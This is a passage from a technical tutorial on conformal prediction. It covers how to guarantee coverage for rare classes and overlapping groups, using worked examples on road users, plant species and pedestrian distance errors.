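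The procedure is the same except that the threshold sits at a higher rank. Suppose the developer uses the r-th smallest of n scores. By the counting argument above, coverage falls below 1 − α exactly when at most n − r of the scores lie in the top α of the class's distribution. The developer therefore picks the smallest r for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − r) ≤ δ.

Vovk derived this condition for split conformal prediction in 2012 and showed that it also follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions. A tolerance region contains a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. The choices for the 50 wheelchair users are as follows.

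| Score used as threshold | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 46th smallest | 90.2% | 43.1% |
| 47th | 92.2% | 25.0% |
| 48th | 94.1% | 11.2% |
| 49th | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| 50th (largest) | 98.0% | 0.5% |

For δ = 0.05, the threshold moves from the 46th score to the 49th. In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) got the same probabilities for these two ranks and tested them in a million simulated calibrations, each followed by 100 new cases. Coverage of the new cases was below 90% in 39.6% of runs with the 46th score as the threshold and in 4.8% with the 49th.

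The prediction sets become larger as a result. If the 49th score is 0.995, the set for an image includes "wheelchair user" whenever the model's output for that class is at least 0.005. The sets grow much less for common classes. For the 9,000 cars, the same level of confidence raises average coverage by only about half a percentage point.

Vovk also gives a shorter formula that bounds the binomial tail instead of computing it. The developer reduces α by √(ln(1/δ)/2n) and then calibrates as usual. With α = 10%, δ = 0.05 and 50 examples, the reduction is 17 percentage points, which would make α negative. The formula only becomes usable with well over 150 examples, so rare classes need the exact calculation.

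If the sets become too large, the developer can promise less. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) let the user choose a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level, and suggest relaxing either one when the intervals get too wide. They work on models that replace expensive engineering simulations, such as simulations of the stresses on an aircraft, where some regions of the aircraft have few data points. They also show how to calculate the guarantee for a threshold that is already in use. With the ordinary 46th score, for example, the developer can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 82.6%. This is a weaker claim than "90% coverage", but it applies to the system that will actually run.

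### Fixing the rank in advance

The developer must choose the rank before looking at the scores. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares high-confidence conformal prediction with the holdout method, in which the developer fixes a threshold and then counts the misses on fresh examples. Both use the same binomial arithmetic. If a fixed threshold covers all 29 wheelchair users in a fresh sample, the developer can be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 90%. But a system with a true coverage of 95% has a 77% chance of missing at least one of the 29 and failing this test. Conformal calibration avoids that risk by adjusting the threshold until the number of misses matches the chosen rank.

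To get a conformal guarantee that holds however many misses turn up, Dietrich and colleagues divide δ by n + 1, which covers all the possible counts at once. This lowers the coverage that the developer can claim with 95% confidence, for example from 82.6% to 73.4% for the 46th of 50 scores.

In an earlier robotics paper, *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) treated the lack of high confidence as a weakness of conformal prediction itself. They built detectors that warn when a drone is about to crash or a robot arm is about to mishandle a mug. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a probability distribution over models, with probability 1 − δ over the training data. On a toy problem, they compared this approach with conformal prediction at an error limit of 5%. The conformal detectors met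 the limit on average, but their error rates varied so much between training sets that many individual detectors exceeded it.

Lowering δ in PAC-Bayes easily reduces the share of bad detectors. In split conformal prediction, using a higher rank is enough, as Vovk's condition had already shown. Farid and colleagues recognised the first point but were too pessimistic in concluding that the reduction is hard with conformal prediction. PAC-Bayes does have the advantage that its bound can guide the model's training as well as its calibration, but it needs plenty of data. For the drone, the researchers used 10,000 simulated environments to train a starting distribution and another 10,000 to optimise the bound. In the easier of two settings, the resulting bound on the error rate was 12.8%, against a true rate of 10.1%. They also observed that, at a given confidence level, a bound for the rarer class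 depends on a fixed number of examples of that class. The binomial condition has the same property, since only n_k enters it.

### The minimum for one class and for twenty

The highest rank available is n, the largest score. Coverage then falls below 1 − α only if none of the n scores lies in the top α of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n. A high-confidence guarantee is thus possible only if

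(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a class needs at least 29 examples, because 0.9^28 is 5.2%, which is above δ, and 0.9^29 is 4.7%, which is below it. Zwart expresses the same limit as the smallest α that a given number of examples can support.

A developer may want the guarantees for all classes to hold at once. If each of 20 classes independently has a 5% chance of falling short, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With ordinary thresholds and 50 examples per class, at least one class is practically certain to have coverage below 90%. The usual remedy is to use the union bound, under which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. Giving each of the 20 classes a δ of 0.05/20, or 0.25%, keeps the chance of any failure to at most 5%.

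| Target coverage | Finite threshold | 95% confidence for one class | 95% confidence for 20 classes jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (α = 0.1) | 9 | 29 | 57 |
| 99% (α = 0.01) | 99 | 299 | 597 |
| 99.9% (α = 0.001) | 999 | 2,995 | 5,989 |

All the numbers are calibration examples per class. One can check each high-confidence entry by computing (1 − α)^n with n equal to the entry and to one less. At 99%, for example, 0.99^298 is 5.004% and 0.99^299 is 4.95%. For 20 classes, 0.99^596 is 0.2504% and 0.99^597 is 0.2479%.

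A good approximation is n ≈ ln(K/δ)/α for K classes. At 95% confidence this is about 3/α for one class and 6/α for 20. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so 1,000 classes need 94 examples each at 90% coverage. The target coverage matters far more, since each additional nine, as in going from 90% to 99%, multiplies the requirement by about ten. The union bound raises the requirement only slightly. If the classes' calibration samples are independent, an exact calculation for 20 classes at 99% coverage gives 594 examples per class instead of 597.

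Fifty wheelchair users are therefore enough for a high-confidence guarantee of 90% coverage in one class, but not enough for the guarantee to hold jointly for 20 classes of this size. Requiring the joint guarantee would put all 20 labels in every prediction set.

A developer should collect more than the minimum number of examples, because at the minimum the threshold is the largest score. A single car mislabelled as a wheelchair user could then push the threshold close to 1 and put the wheelchair-user label into nearly every set. With 46 examples the developer can disregard the highest score, and with 61 the two highest, while keeping 95% confidence.

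Zwart recommends a second labelled sample for testing, to measure quantities besides coverage, such as how often a set contains a single label and how often that label is wrong. Splitting the 50 wheelchair users equally between calibration and testing would leave 25 for calibration, fewer than the 29 required.

### Thin groups in a survey

In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested separate calibration on groups this small. They used a Pew survey of 4,591 Americans to predict how positive or negative a person expected AI's impact to be, on a five-step scale. Race and education together defined 12 groups, with 32 to 355 people each in the calibration set. Three had fewer than 50.

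With a shared threshold and the best of Rafe and Das's four models, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points over 100 random splits. Separate thresholds widened the gap to 14.7 points and enlarged the average prediction set from 3.24 to 3.28 labels. Rafe and Das conclude that separate calibration does not reliably make coverage fair in such surveys. They argue that thresholds estimated from a few dozen people are too sensitive to the peculiarities of the sample.

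The Beta distribution supports this explanation. With 32 calibration examples, realised coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so some of the 12 groups will be far from 90% in any one split. Noise from testing also contributes to the gap. The smallest groups had only about 30 people in the test set, which adds an error of another 5 points or so to their measured coverage. The gap between the highest and lowest of 12 such noisy figures would be large even if every group had a true coverage of exactly 90%. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over all the splits before computing the gap, the gap with a shared threshold was only 5.6 points.

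Separate thresholds did help the worst-off group. Average coverage of Black college graduates, with 45 people in the calibration set, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%, although their prediction sets grew by 0.44 labels. The study is thus evidence that coverage is erratic when a group has few calibration examples, which is consistent with the average guarantee. Moving each group's threshold part of the way towards the shared one, a simple form of pooling, brought the gap to 13.3 points with almost no increase in set size.

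### Finding the rare cases

The sample sizes in the table count only examples of the rare class, but a developer who labels images as they arrive must label many others to find them. If images are independent and a share p of them belong to the class, the number of its examples among n images follows a binomial distribution, as Aldirawi and Guo note, with mean np. Wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the road users, so the developer must label 200 images, on average, to find each one.

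Collecting the 29 examples needed for 90% coverage therefore takes about 5,800 labelled images on average, or about 7,700 if the developer wants a 95% chance of finding that many. For 99% coverage the average rises to 59,800 images, and for 99.9% to 599,000. If 20 classes must reach 99.9% jointly and the rarest is this rare, the developer needs about 1.2 million images. The rarest class determines how many images are needed, because the same images supply more than enough examples of the common classes.

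The developer may keep labelling until they have found the required number of wheelchair users, because that decision depends only on the labels. Stopping once the threshold looks low enough would make the decision depend on the scores and invalidate the guarantee.

Searching for images of wheelchair users takes less work than waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. A class-conditional guarantee still holds if the images are typical of the class, but fifty pictures taken outside a hospital could all show similar chairs in similar light.

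Using the network to find candidates is riskier still. Suppose labellers check only images in which the output for "wheelchair user" is at least 0.02. The calibration set will then contain no wheelchair users with scores above 0.98, who are the ones the network recognises worst. If they make up 20% of all wheelchair users, a threshold that covers 90% of the rest covers only 72% of the class. Collecting more images in the same way would not correct this. To avoid it, the developer can choose places and times at random and have people label everything there, or find wheelchair users through a source that does not depend on the network's output.

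## Borrowing calibration data from other classes

A developer with too few images of wheelchair users can also use images of other classes to set the threshold for that class. The crudest way is to use one threshold for all classes, but this does not guarantee coverage for any one class. If the developer instead sets each class's threshold only from its own examples, a class with too few examples enters every prediction set. Since 2023, statisticians have proposed several compromises. Most give up the guarantee for each class to get smaller prediction sets, and they differ in what they guarantee instead.

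### Clusters of classes with similar scores

Two classes can safely share a threshold if their scores have the same distribution. Ding and colleagues built clustered conformal prediction on this idea in the 2023 paper where they also measured class coverage on ImageNet. The method works as follows with a 90% target.

1. Split the calibration set at random into two parts.
2. Put every class with fewer than nine examples in the first part into a fallback cluster.
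3. Summarise each remaining class by five quantiles of its scores in the first part, at the 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% levels.
4. Group classes with similar summaries by k-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each class to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its classes, and repeats. A class with n examples has weight √n in these averages.
5. In the second part, calibrate each cluster as if it were a single class. For the fallback cluster, use the threshold from all scores in the second part, whatever their class.
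6. For a new input, admit each label whose score is no larger than the threshold of its cluster.

The clusters depend only on the first part of the data, so they are ordinary Mondrian cells for the second part, and each has at least 90% coverage. The fallback cluster has no such guarantee, because its threshold is computed from the data of all classes.

The guarantee for a single class depends on how alike the classes in its cluster are. Ding and colleagues measure this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of two classes that score at or below the threshold. If no two classes in a cluster are more than ε apart, any threshold covers each class at a rate within ε of the cluster's average, so each class has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. For example, if the target is 90% and a cluster consists of wheelchair users and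 cyclists, with a distance of 0.08 between them, the guarantee for wheelchair users is 82%.

A developer can rarely quantify ε. Even two samples of 20 scores from the same distribution typically lie about 0.25 apart by chance. The classes that most need to borrow data therefore have too few examples to show that borrowing is justified.

Clustering also uses most of the data. Ding and colleagues choose the split and the number of clusters so that each cluster has at least about 150 examples for setting its threshold. With 1,000 classes and 50 examples of each, their rule uses 93% of the examples for clustering and the other 3,488 to set 23 thresholds.

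They tested the method on ImageNet and three other image collections: CIFAR-100 (100 classes of everyday things), Places365 (365 kinds of scene) and iNaturalist (663 families of living things). Only iNaturalist was strongly imbalanced. The table shows results with an average of 20 calibration examples per class and one minus the softmax output as the score. The first number in each cell is the coverage gap, the average distance in percentage points between a class's coverage and 90%. The second is the average set size.

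| Dataset | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.4 / 23.0 | 3.9 / 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.0 / 7.9 | 5.6 / 19.3 | 3.6 / 8.9 |
| Places365 | 4.5 / 6.9 | 5.4 / 18.0 | 3.9 / 7.1 |
| iNaturalist | 7.0 / 3.1 | 7.8 / 364.0 | 6.4 / 3.4 |

Clustering had the smallest gap on all four datasets, and its prediction sets were only slightly larger than those from a shared threshold. However, the gap also counts coverage above 90% as an error, which puts separate thresholds at a disadvantage. A class with an infinite threshold has 100% coverage, so it contributes a gap of ten points even though its guarantee holds.

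With an average of ten examples per class on iNaturalist, separate thresholds gave sets averaging 469.4 labels, or 71% of all the families. Most families probably had fewer than nine examples and so were included in every set. The shared threshold and clustering both gave sets averaging 3.1 labels, but clustering barely improved coverage (a gap of 6.9 points, against 7.0 for the shared threshold). With so little data, most families must have been assigned to the fallback cluster, which uses the shared threshold. At 75 examples per class, separate thresholds had a smaller gap than clustering (4.8 points against 5.3), but their sets still averaged 55.3 labels, against 3.8 for clustering.

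Ding and colleagues recommend a shared threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, and clustering when classes average roughly 20 to 75. They consider separate thresholds a good choice once even the rarest class has about 100. These limits come from their four datasets and vary with the choice of score. For example, with adaptive prediction sets on ImageNet, a shared threshold did as well as clustering at 20 examples per class.

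### Adding a condition on rank

Shi, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration*, keep a separate threshold for each class and try to make the prediction sets smaller. They include a label only if its score is within its class's threshold and the label is among the model's top k guesses for the image, where k can differ from class to class.

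The top-k error e of a class is the share of its cases in which the model ranks the true label below k-th place. The method picks the smallest k for which e is less than α, then sets the score threshold with a miscoverage level of α − e. The prediction set omits the true label only if the label ranks below k-th place or fails the score threshold, which happens with probability at most e + (α − e) = α.

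Suppose the network ranks "wheelchair user" first of the three labels for fewer than 90% of wheelchair users, and last for 4%. Then k is 2, the score test may fail for another 6%, and the threshold rises from the 46th of the 50 scores to the 48th. In the image with outputs of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03, "wheelchair user" passes the score test but fails the rank test because it comes third, so the set is {car, pedestrian} instead of all three labels.

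The proof assumes that the developer knows the top-k error exactly. In practice, if the error rate is 4% among 50 images (two images), the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. If it were 14%, the rank test alone would break the guarantee. Shi and colleagues allow for this estimation error by raising the target coverage by g/√n for a class with n examples, and they tune g on the calibration data. With 50 examples, even the smallest g they consider (0.25) adds 3.5 percentage points. This margin is sensible, but the theorem does not cover it. A developer could recover an exact guarantee by choosing k on separate data, giving every label ranked below k an infinite score, and then calibrating each class as usual.

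On ImageNet, with one minus the softmax output as the score, adding the rank condition to separate thresholds reduced the average set from 24.4 labels to 6.5, compared with 8.8 for clustering. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the rank condition changed nothing. Shi and colleagues also tested networks trained on imbalanced data, but they kept the calibration and test data balanced, so these tests give little evidence about classes that are also rare in the calibration data. The method borrows no examples from other classes, so a class with only five calibration images has an infinite score threshold and a rank condition set from those five images.

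### Aiming for macro-coverage

Many real datasets have a long tail of classes with even fewer examples. *Predicted Class Correction* reports that the median species has only three examples outside the training data in Pl@ntNet-300K (plants) and two in iNaturalist-2018 (mostly plants and animals).

In their later paper on long-tailed classification, Ding and colleagues propose a more modest goal for such data: macro-coverage, the unweighted average of the class-conditional coverages. A species with three photographs counts as much as one with three thousand. In the road-user example, all three coverage patterns averaged about 90% across images, but their macro-coverage is 90% for even coverage, 59% when the sets omit every wheelchair user, and 36% when they cover mostly cars.

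To raise macro-coverage, Ding and colleagues base the score on prevalence-adjusted softmax, which divides the model's output for a label by that class's share of the training data. The score is minus this ratio. They still apply one threshold to all classes. For the image with outputs of 0.70 for "car", 0.27 for "pedestrian" and 0.03 for "wheelchair user", the ratios are 0.78, 2.8 and 6.0. "Wheelchair user" is now the first label to enter the set, because its output of 0.03 is six times the class's share of the training data.

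With the true probabilities, dividing each label's probability p(y | x) by its prevalence p(y) gives the highest possible macro-coverage for a given average set size. Adding label y to the sets for images that look like x increases the average set size in proportion to p(x), the frequency of such images overall. It increases the coverage of class y in proportion to p(x | y), their frequency within the class. A method should therefore add labels in descending order of p(x | y)/p(x), which equals p(y | x)/p(y) by Bayes' rule. A real network only estimates these probabilities, and the threshold still comes from marginal calibration, so the method guarantees marginal coverage but not macro-coverage.

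On Pl@ntNet-300K with a 90% coverage target, a shared threshold on the ordinary softmax score gave sets averaging 1.57 labels, but coverage was below 50% for 421 of the 1,081 species. Using a separate threshold for each species left none below 50%, but the sets averaged 780 labels. Prevalence-adjusted softmax reduced the number of species below 50% to 180, with sets averaging 2.57 labels. These species counts are rough because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test photographs. Ding and colleagues built smaller versions of the datasets with 100 test photographs per class and found similar results for averages such as macro-coverage.

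A developer can also give some classes more weight than others. Ding and colleagues multiplied the ratio by up to 1,000 for 33 plant species at risk of extinction. This raised coverage for those species and made the prediction sets slightly larger, with no visible effect on coverage for the other species.

### Interpolating between thresholds

The same paper offers a second method, which mixes the two familiar thresholds. For each class, the new threshold is

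τ · (separate threshold) + (1 − τ) · (shared threshold),

where τ is a weight between 0 and 1. If a class has too few examples for a finite threshold of its own, the method uses 1, the highest possible softmax score. With the earlier thresholds of 0.98 for "wheelchair user" and 0.80 for all classes together, τ = 0.5 gives 0.89. The moderate improvement that Rafe and Das found in their survey came from the same kind of mixture.

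The guarantee is marginal coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 80% when both thresholds are calibrated at 90%. A mixture of two thresholds is never below the smaller one, so it can exclude the true label only if at least one of them does. Each does so with probability at most α, so the mixture does so with probability at most 2α. The bound is nearly tight, since Ding and colleagues construct an artificial case in which coverage is 1 − 2α + α², or 81%. Coverage on their real datasets was close to 90%, but a developer who needs a proven 90% has to calibrate both thresholds at 95%. When τ is below 1, the method has no coverage guarantee for individual classes.

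Moving slightly away from separate thresholds makes the sets far smaller. On iNaturalist-2018, the average set contained 7,430 of the 8,142 species at τ = 1 but only 55.8 at τ = 0.99. On Pl@ntNet-300K, the average fell from 780 to 7.6. A class with a threshold of 1 enters every set, however small its output. If the shared threshold is 0.80, then τ = 0.99 lowers that class's threshold to 0.998, so the class enters a set only if its output is at least 0.002. With thousands of species, few labels reach 0.002 for a given photograph.

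Ding and colleagues also simulated expert users, who pick the right label whenever the set contains it, and guessers, who pick a label from the set at random. With the very large sets from separate thresholds, the experts did well but the guessers were almost always wrong. Prevalence-adjusted softmax worked well for both, and its results were more even across classes than those of the ordinary score.

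A more complex variant, fuzzy class-wise prediction, computes each class's threshold from all calibration examples but gives more weight to those from similar classes. One way to measure similarity is by how common the classes are in the training data. A final calibration step on held-out examples restores marginal coverage of 1 − α. In the experiments, the variant did no better than simple interpolation, so its advantage is the stronger marginal guarantee.

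### Guaranteeing macro-coverage

Bhattacharyya and colleagues showed in June 2026 how to guarantee macro-coverage. Their method, label-weighted conformal prediction, uses one threshold for all classes but changes how much each calibration example counts.

1. Give each class the same total weight, 1/K for K classes, and divide it equally among the class's calibration examples.
2. Find the largest weight of any single example, and call it Δ. It belongs to an example of the rarest class.
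3. Sort all scores from smallest to largest and add up their weights until the total reaches 1 − α + Δ. The score at which this happens is the threshold.

The correction Δ accounts for the test example. If a new image of a wheelchair user replaced one of the 50 in the calibration set, the replaced image would be covered as often as the new one is with the original set, because the 51 images are exchangeable. The swap moves at most Δ of the total weight, so raising the target by Δ is enough to offset its effect on the threshold.

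With three classes of road user, each class has a weight of 1/3, and each of the 50 wheelchair users has a weight of 1/150. The weights of the scores at or below the threshold must therefore add up to 90% + 0.67%, or 90.67%. Suppose every wheelchair user scores higher than every car and every pedestrian. An ordinary shared threshold would cover none of the wheelchair users. In the weighted method, cars and pedestrians contribute 66.67%, so the threshold has to include 36 of the 50 wheelchair users to reach the other 24%. Coverage of wheelchair users is then 36/51, or about 71%.

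This is a large improvement on 0% but still 19 points below the target, while macro-coverage is (100 + 100 + 71)/3, or just over 90%. With more classes, macro-coverage can meet the target even when coverage of individual classes falls further below it. With ten classes, the other nine contribute 90%, and covering a single wheelchair user is enough to reach the required 90.2%. The threshold is then the lowest of the 50 scores, and only about 2% of wheelchair users are covered. With 1,000 classes, 100 of them could have no coverage.

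| Classes | Coverage of all other classes | Coverage of wheelchair users | Macro-coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 71% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 2% | 90.2% |

In return, the method needs very little data. With 1,000 classes and one calibration example of each, Δ is only 0.1 percentage points, whereas separate thresholds would need nine examples of each class. Classes without examples are harder to handle because the method has to treat their scores as infinite. If these classes hold more than about 10% of the total weight, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains all labels.

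The developer may lower the weights of such classes after counting the examples in each class, as long as they do not look at the scores. The guarantee then excludes any class with zero weight. The weights can also express other priorities, such as equal weight for each plant genus instead of each species. To guarantee marginal coverage and macro-coverage at once, the developer computes a threshold for each and uses the larger one.

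Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the method on the smaller versions of the two datasets, which have 330 plant species and 857 iNaturalist-2018 classes. On the iNaturalist classes with a 90% target, a shared threshold with prevalence-adjusted softmax reached a macro-coverage of 89.8% with 7.2 labels per set. Label weighting raised this to 90.1% and added only 0.3 labels per set. Separate thresholds gave 94.0% with 206.4 labels per set. For the plants, they also gave the 33 rarest species ten times the weight of the others. Average coverage with these weights was 65.6% for a shared threshold with the ordinary softmax score and 90.1% for label weighting.

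### Classes with no calibration data

A class can have no calibration examples if the developer needs all its examples for training. *Predicted Class Correction*, published in October 2026, sets a threshold for such a class from what the trained network has learned about it. A typical network's last layer has a list of weights for each class, which it combines with features of the image to compute the class's output. The network tends to confuse two classes if their weights are similar, and both may then need a looser threshold.

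For each class with calibration data, the method measures the difference between the class's own threshold and the shared one. It then fits a regression that predicts this difference from nine descriptors. Seven are the size of the class's weight vector, its constant term, and various distances to other classes' weight vectors and to the average of all the vectors. The other two are the spread of the nearest vectors and the number of labelled examples, which indicates how common the class is. The regression can then predict a difference for every class, including those without calibration data.

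Applying the full predictions can greatly reduce worst-class coverage, because one badly predicted class is enough to lower it. The method therefore shrinks all predictions, typically to about a tenth of their size. Finally, it adds a single constant, chosen on calibration examples, to all thresholds so that marginal coverage returns to its target.

To test this, the researchers deleted the calibration data of 300 ImageNet classes and compared methods at the same average set size of 1.22 labels. Worst-class coverage among these classes rose by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0). An ideal correction that used the test labels would have gained 14.0 points. For one class of audio equipment, coverage rose from 65.8% to 75.0%. None of the eight existing methods compared, including clustering, interpolation and the rank condition, had a gain clearly above zero.

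The regression may not be essential. Clustering the classes by the same descriptors gained 5.4 points, and the experiment could not distinguish the two approaches. Because the average set size was fixed, the gain came with lower coverage for other classes. In the first of the five random splits, 11% of classes gained coverage and 43% lost an average of 0.4 points.

The method guarantees marginal coverage only for cases from classes that have calibration data, and only if the constant is computed from examples not used in the earlier steps. For a class without data, the only way to guarantee coverage is the trivial one of including its label in every set, because the calibration set would be the same whether the network recognises that class well or not at all.

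The ImageNet gain also may not carry over to truly rare classes. The 300 classes lacked calibration data only because the researchers had deleted it, and the network had trained on plenty of images of each. When the researchers distorted the weight lists as much as rare plants' lists differ from those of other plants, the gain turned into a loss of 1.4 points. On Pl@ntNet-300K, the gain was 1.9 points among species with at least 75 test photographs, but these make up less than a tenth of all species. The method had no effect on iNaturalist-2018, where it shrank its corrections to zero, or on ImageNet at a target of 99%.

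Testing any of these methods on rare classes is difficult. On ImageNet, even the ideal correction showed no measurable improvement in worst-class coverage when there were fewer than about 35 test examples per class. About 83% of the classes in Pl@ntNet-300K and 97% of those in iNaturalist-2018 have fewer than 30 test examples. If a method shows no gain on these datasets, that may be because there are too few test examples to detect one.

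### Training for better scores

All of these methods use an already trained network, but a developer can also train the network to give rare classes better scores. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for large prediction sets during training, with a separate weight for each class that grows as long as the sets for that class are too large. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, this reduced the average set size from 9.25 to 4.99 labels and the coverage gap from 5.3 to 4.4 points.

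In *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data*, Kasa, Lowe and Taylor (2026) train a network on groups of three images, two from one class and one from another. They add the network's outputs for the three images, and the network has to identify the class that appears twice. On Pl@ntNet-300K with a 90% marginal target, macro-coverage rose from 56.1% to 67.0%, and the average set grew from 3.1 labels to 3.4.

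The coverage guarantee still comes from the calibration after training, not from either kind of training. Both studies calibrated with a shared threshold, so they guaranteed only marginal coverage. A developer could combine the better network with any of the other calibration methods.

### Guarantees, data and set sizes

The table compares the methods at a 90% target. The last column gives the average set size in one experiment. The number in brackets is the average size with separate thresholds on the same data.

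| Method | Guarantee | Calibration data needed | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 90% on average over all cases | 9 examples in total | 1.6 (780), Pl@ntNet-300K |
| Separate thresholds | 90% in each class | 9 examples per class | See brackets |
| Clustered | 90% in each cluster and 90% − ε in each class, except in the fallback cluster | 9 per class to join a cluster, plus more to set the thresholds | 3.4 (364), iNaturalist families |
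| Rank-calibrated | 90% in each class if the top-k errors are known | At least as much as separate thresholds, plus enough to estimate the top-k errors | 6.5 (24.4), ImageNet |
| Prevalence-adjusted softmax | 90% on average over all cases | 9 examples in total | 2.6 (780), Pl@ntNet-300K |
| Interpolated | 80% on average over all cases | 9 examples in total | 7.6 (780), Pl@ntNet-300K, τ = 0.99 |
| Label-weighted | 90% macro-coverage | Examples from classes with slightly more than 90% of the weight | 7.5 (206), 857 iNaturalist classes |
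| Predicted Class Correction | 90% on average over cases from classes with calibration data | None for the class itself, but examples of other classes | 1.2 (no finite threshold), ImageNet |

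## Coverage for groups that overlap

An image of a pedestrian crossing the road at night in the rain belongs to at least three groups for which a developer may want 90% coverage: images of pedestrians, images taken at night and images taken in rain. Separate calibration requires each image to belong to exactly one group, so it doesn't work directly on these three. The developer could instead calibrate each combination of groups separately. If every combination has 90% coverage, so does every group, because each group consists of whole combinations.

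The number of combinations can become too large, reaching 2^m for m groups. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain and glare, give up to 1,024. The 950 pedestrians in the calibration set would then average less than one per combination, and any combination with fewer than nine pedestrians gets an infinite threshold. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, point out that this weakens the guarantee even for a large group if the other groups split it into many small pieces. Methods for overlapping groups avoid the problem by keeping all of a group's examples together.

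### The most cautious threshold

The simplest such method comes from Barber and colleagues. The developer calibrates a threshold for each group separately, then gives each new case the largest threshold among its groups. An image from a rainy night gets the larger of the night and rain thresholds. Each group's guarantee still holds because, for example, every night image gets at least the night threshold, which alone covers 90% of night images.

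However, the resulting sets can be much too large. Suppose the driver-assistance system also estimates the distance to each pedestrian, and the score is the error in metres. The prediction set is then the estimate plus or minus the threshold. On dry days, a threshold of 1 metre is enough. In other conditions, the errors are spread evenly between zero and a maximum of 8 metres on dry nights, 4 metres on rainy days and 12 metres on rainy nights. For every 200 pedestrians on dry nights, there are 100 on rainy days and 100 on rainy nights. For simplicity, assume that the developer knows these distributions exactly.

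The night threshold is 8.4 metres, which covers all the dry nights and 70% of the rainy ones, or 270 of 300 pedestrians. The rain threshold is 9.6 metres, which covers all the rainy days and 80% of the rainy nights. Rainy nights get the larger threshold, so coverage at night rises to 93.3%. Intervals that are too wide are a bigger problem than the extra coverage. On rainy days the interval extends 9.6 metres each way, although the error is never more than 4 metres, because the rainy nights determine the threshold for the whole rain group.

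### A correction for each group

A better method gives each group a correction and adds up the corrections of all the groups a case belongs to. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, call it BatchGCP, short for "batch group-conditional predictor". The threshold for input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ λ_g, with the sum running over all groups g that contain x.

Here f₀ is any starting threshold, such as the 1 metre for dry days, and λ_g is the correction for group g, which can be negative. Calibration has to find corrections that give every group the right coverage at the same time.

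It does so with quantile regression, which chooses the corrections to minimise a quantity called pinball loss. For a threshold t and a score s, the loss is

- (1 − α)(s − t) if s is at least t, and
- α(t − s) if s is below t.

With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 for a threshold that is 1 metre too low and 0.1 for one that is 1 metre too high. If we use a single threshold for all cases and raise it by a tiny amount ε, the total loss falls by 0.9ε for each score above the threshold and rises by 0.1ε for each score below it. At the minimum these changes cancel out, so nine times as many scores lie below the threshold as above it. The best single threshold therefore covers 90% of cases.

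The same reasoning works for each correction. Raising λ_night by ε raises the threshold by ε for every night image, whatever other groups that image belongs to, and leaves all daytime images alone. If the scores vary continuously, so that none lies exactly on its threshold, the changes cancel out when

α · P(S ≤ f(X), X at night) = (1 − α) · P(S > f(X), X at night).

Adding (1 − α) · P(S ≤ f(X), X at night) to both sides gives

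P(S ≤ f(X), X at night) = (1 − α) · P(X at night).

Dividing by P(X at night) shows that coverage at night is exactly 1 − α. Each group has one such equation and one correction that can be adjusted to satisfy it. Pinball loss is convex in the corrections, so any local minimum is a global minimum, and standard software can find it quickly. If the groups don't overlap, each equation involves only its own group's correction, and each group gets its own 90% quantile, as in separate calibration.

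In the distance example, the solution is a correction of 6.4 metres for night and 2.8 metres for rain. The thresholds are then 7.4 metres on dry nights, 3.8 on rainy days and 10.2 on rainy nights.

| Conditions | Pedestrians | Largest error | Most cautious threshold | Its coverage | Threshold with corrections | Its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry night | 200 | 8 m | 8.4 m | 100% | 7.4 m | 92.5% |
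| Rainy day | 100 | 4 m | 9.6 m | 100% | 3.8 m | 95% |
| Rainy night | 100 | 12 m | 9.6 m | 80% | 10.2 m | 85% |
| **All at night** | 300 | | | **93.3%** | | **90%** |
| **All in rain** | 200 | | | **90%** | | **90%** |

Both groups now have exactly 90% coverage, and the average threshold falls from 9.0 to 7.2 metres. Jung and colleagues saw the same pattern in US Census data, where BatchGCP's coverage was very close to the target in every group, while the most cautious threshold clearly over-covered some groups.

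Coverage on rainy nights is still only 85%. Night and rain together make the errors larger than two separate corrections can allow for, and neither group's guarantee applies to the overlap alone. If the developer cares about rainy nights, they have to list rainy nights as a third group. Three corrections can then give each group exactly 90% coverage.

Coverage in every listed group doesn't guarantee overall coverage either, as Aldirawi and Guo note. Suppose coverage is 100% on rainy nights, 85% on dry nights and 80% on rainy days, and that it averages 90% both at night and in rain. Then only 87.5% of all these pedestrians are covered, because the rainy nights count towards both groups' coverage but only once towards the total. Adding "all cases" to the list of groups fixes this.

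### Including the new case in the fit

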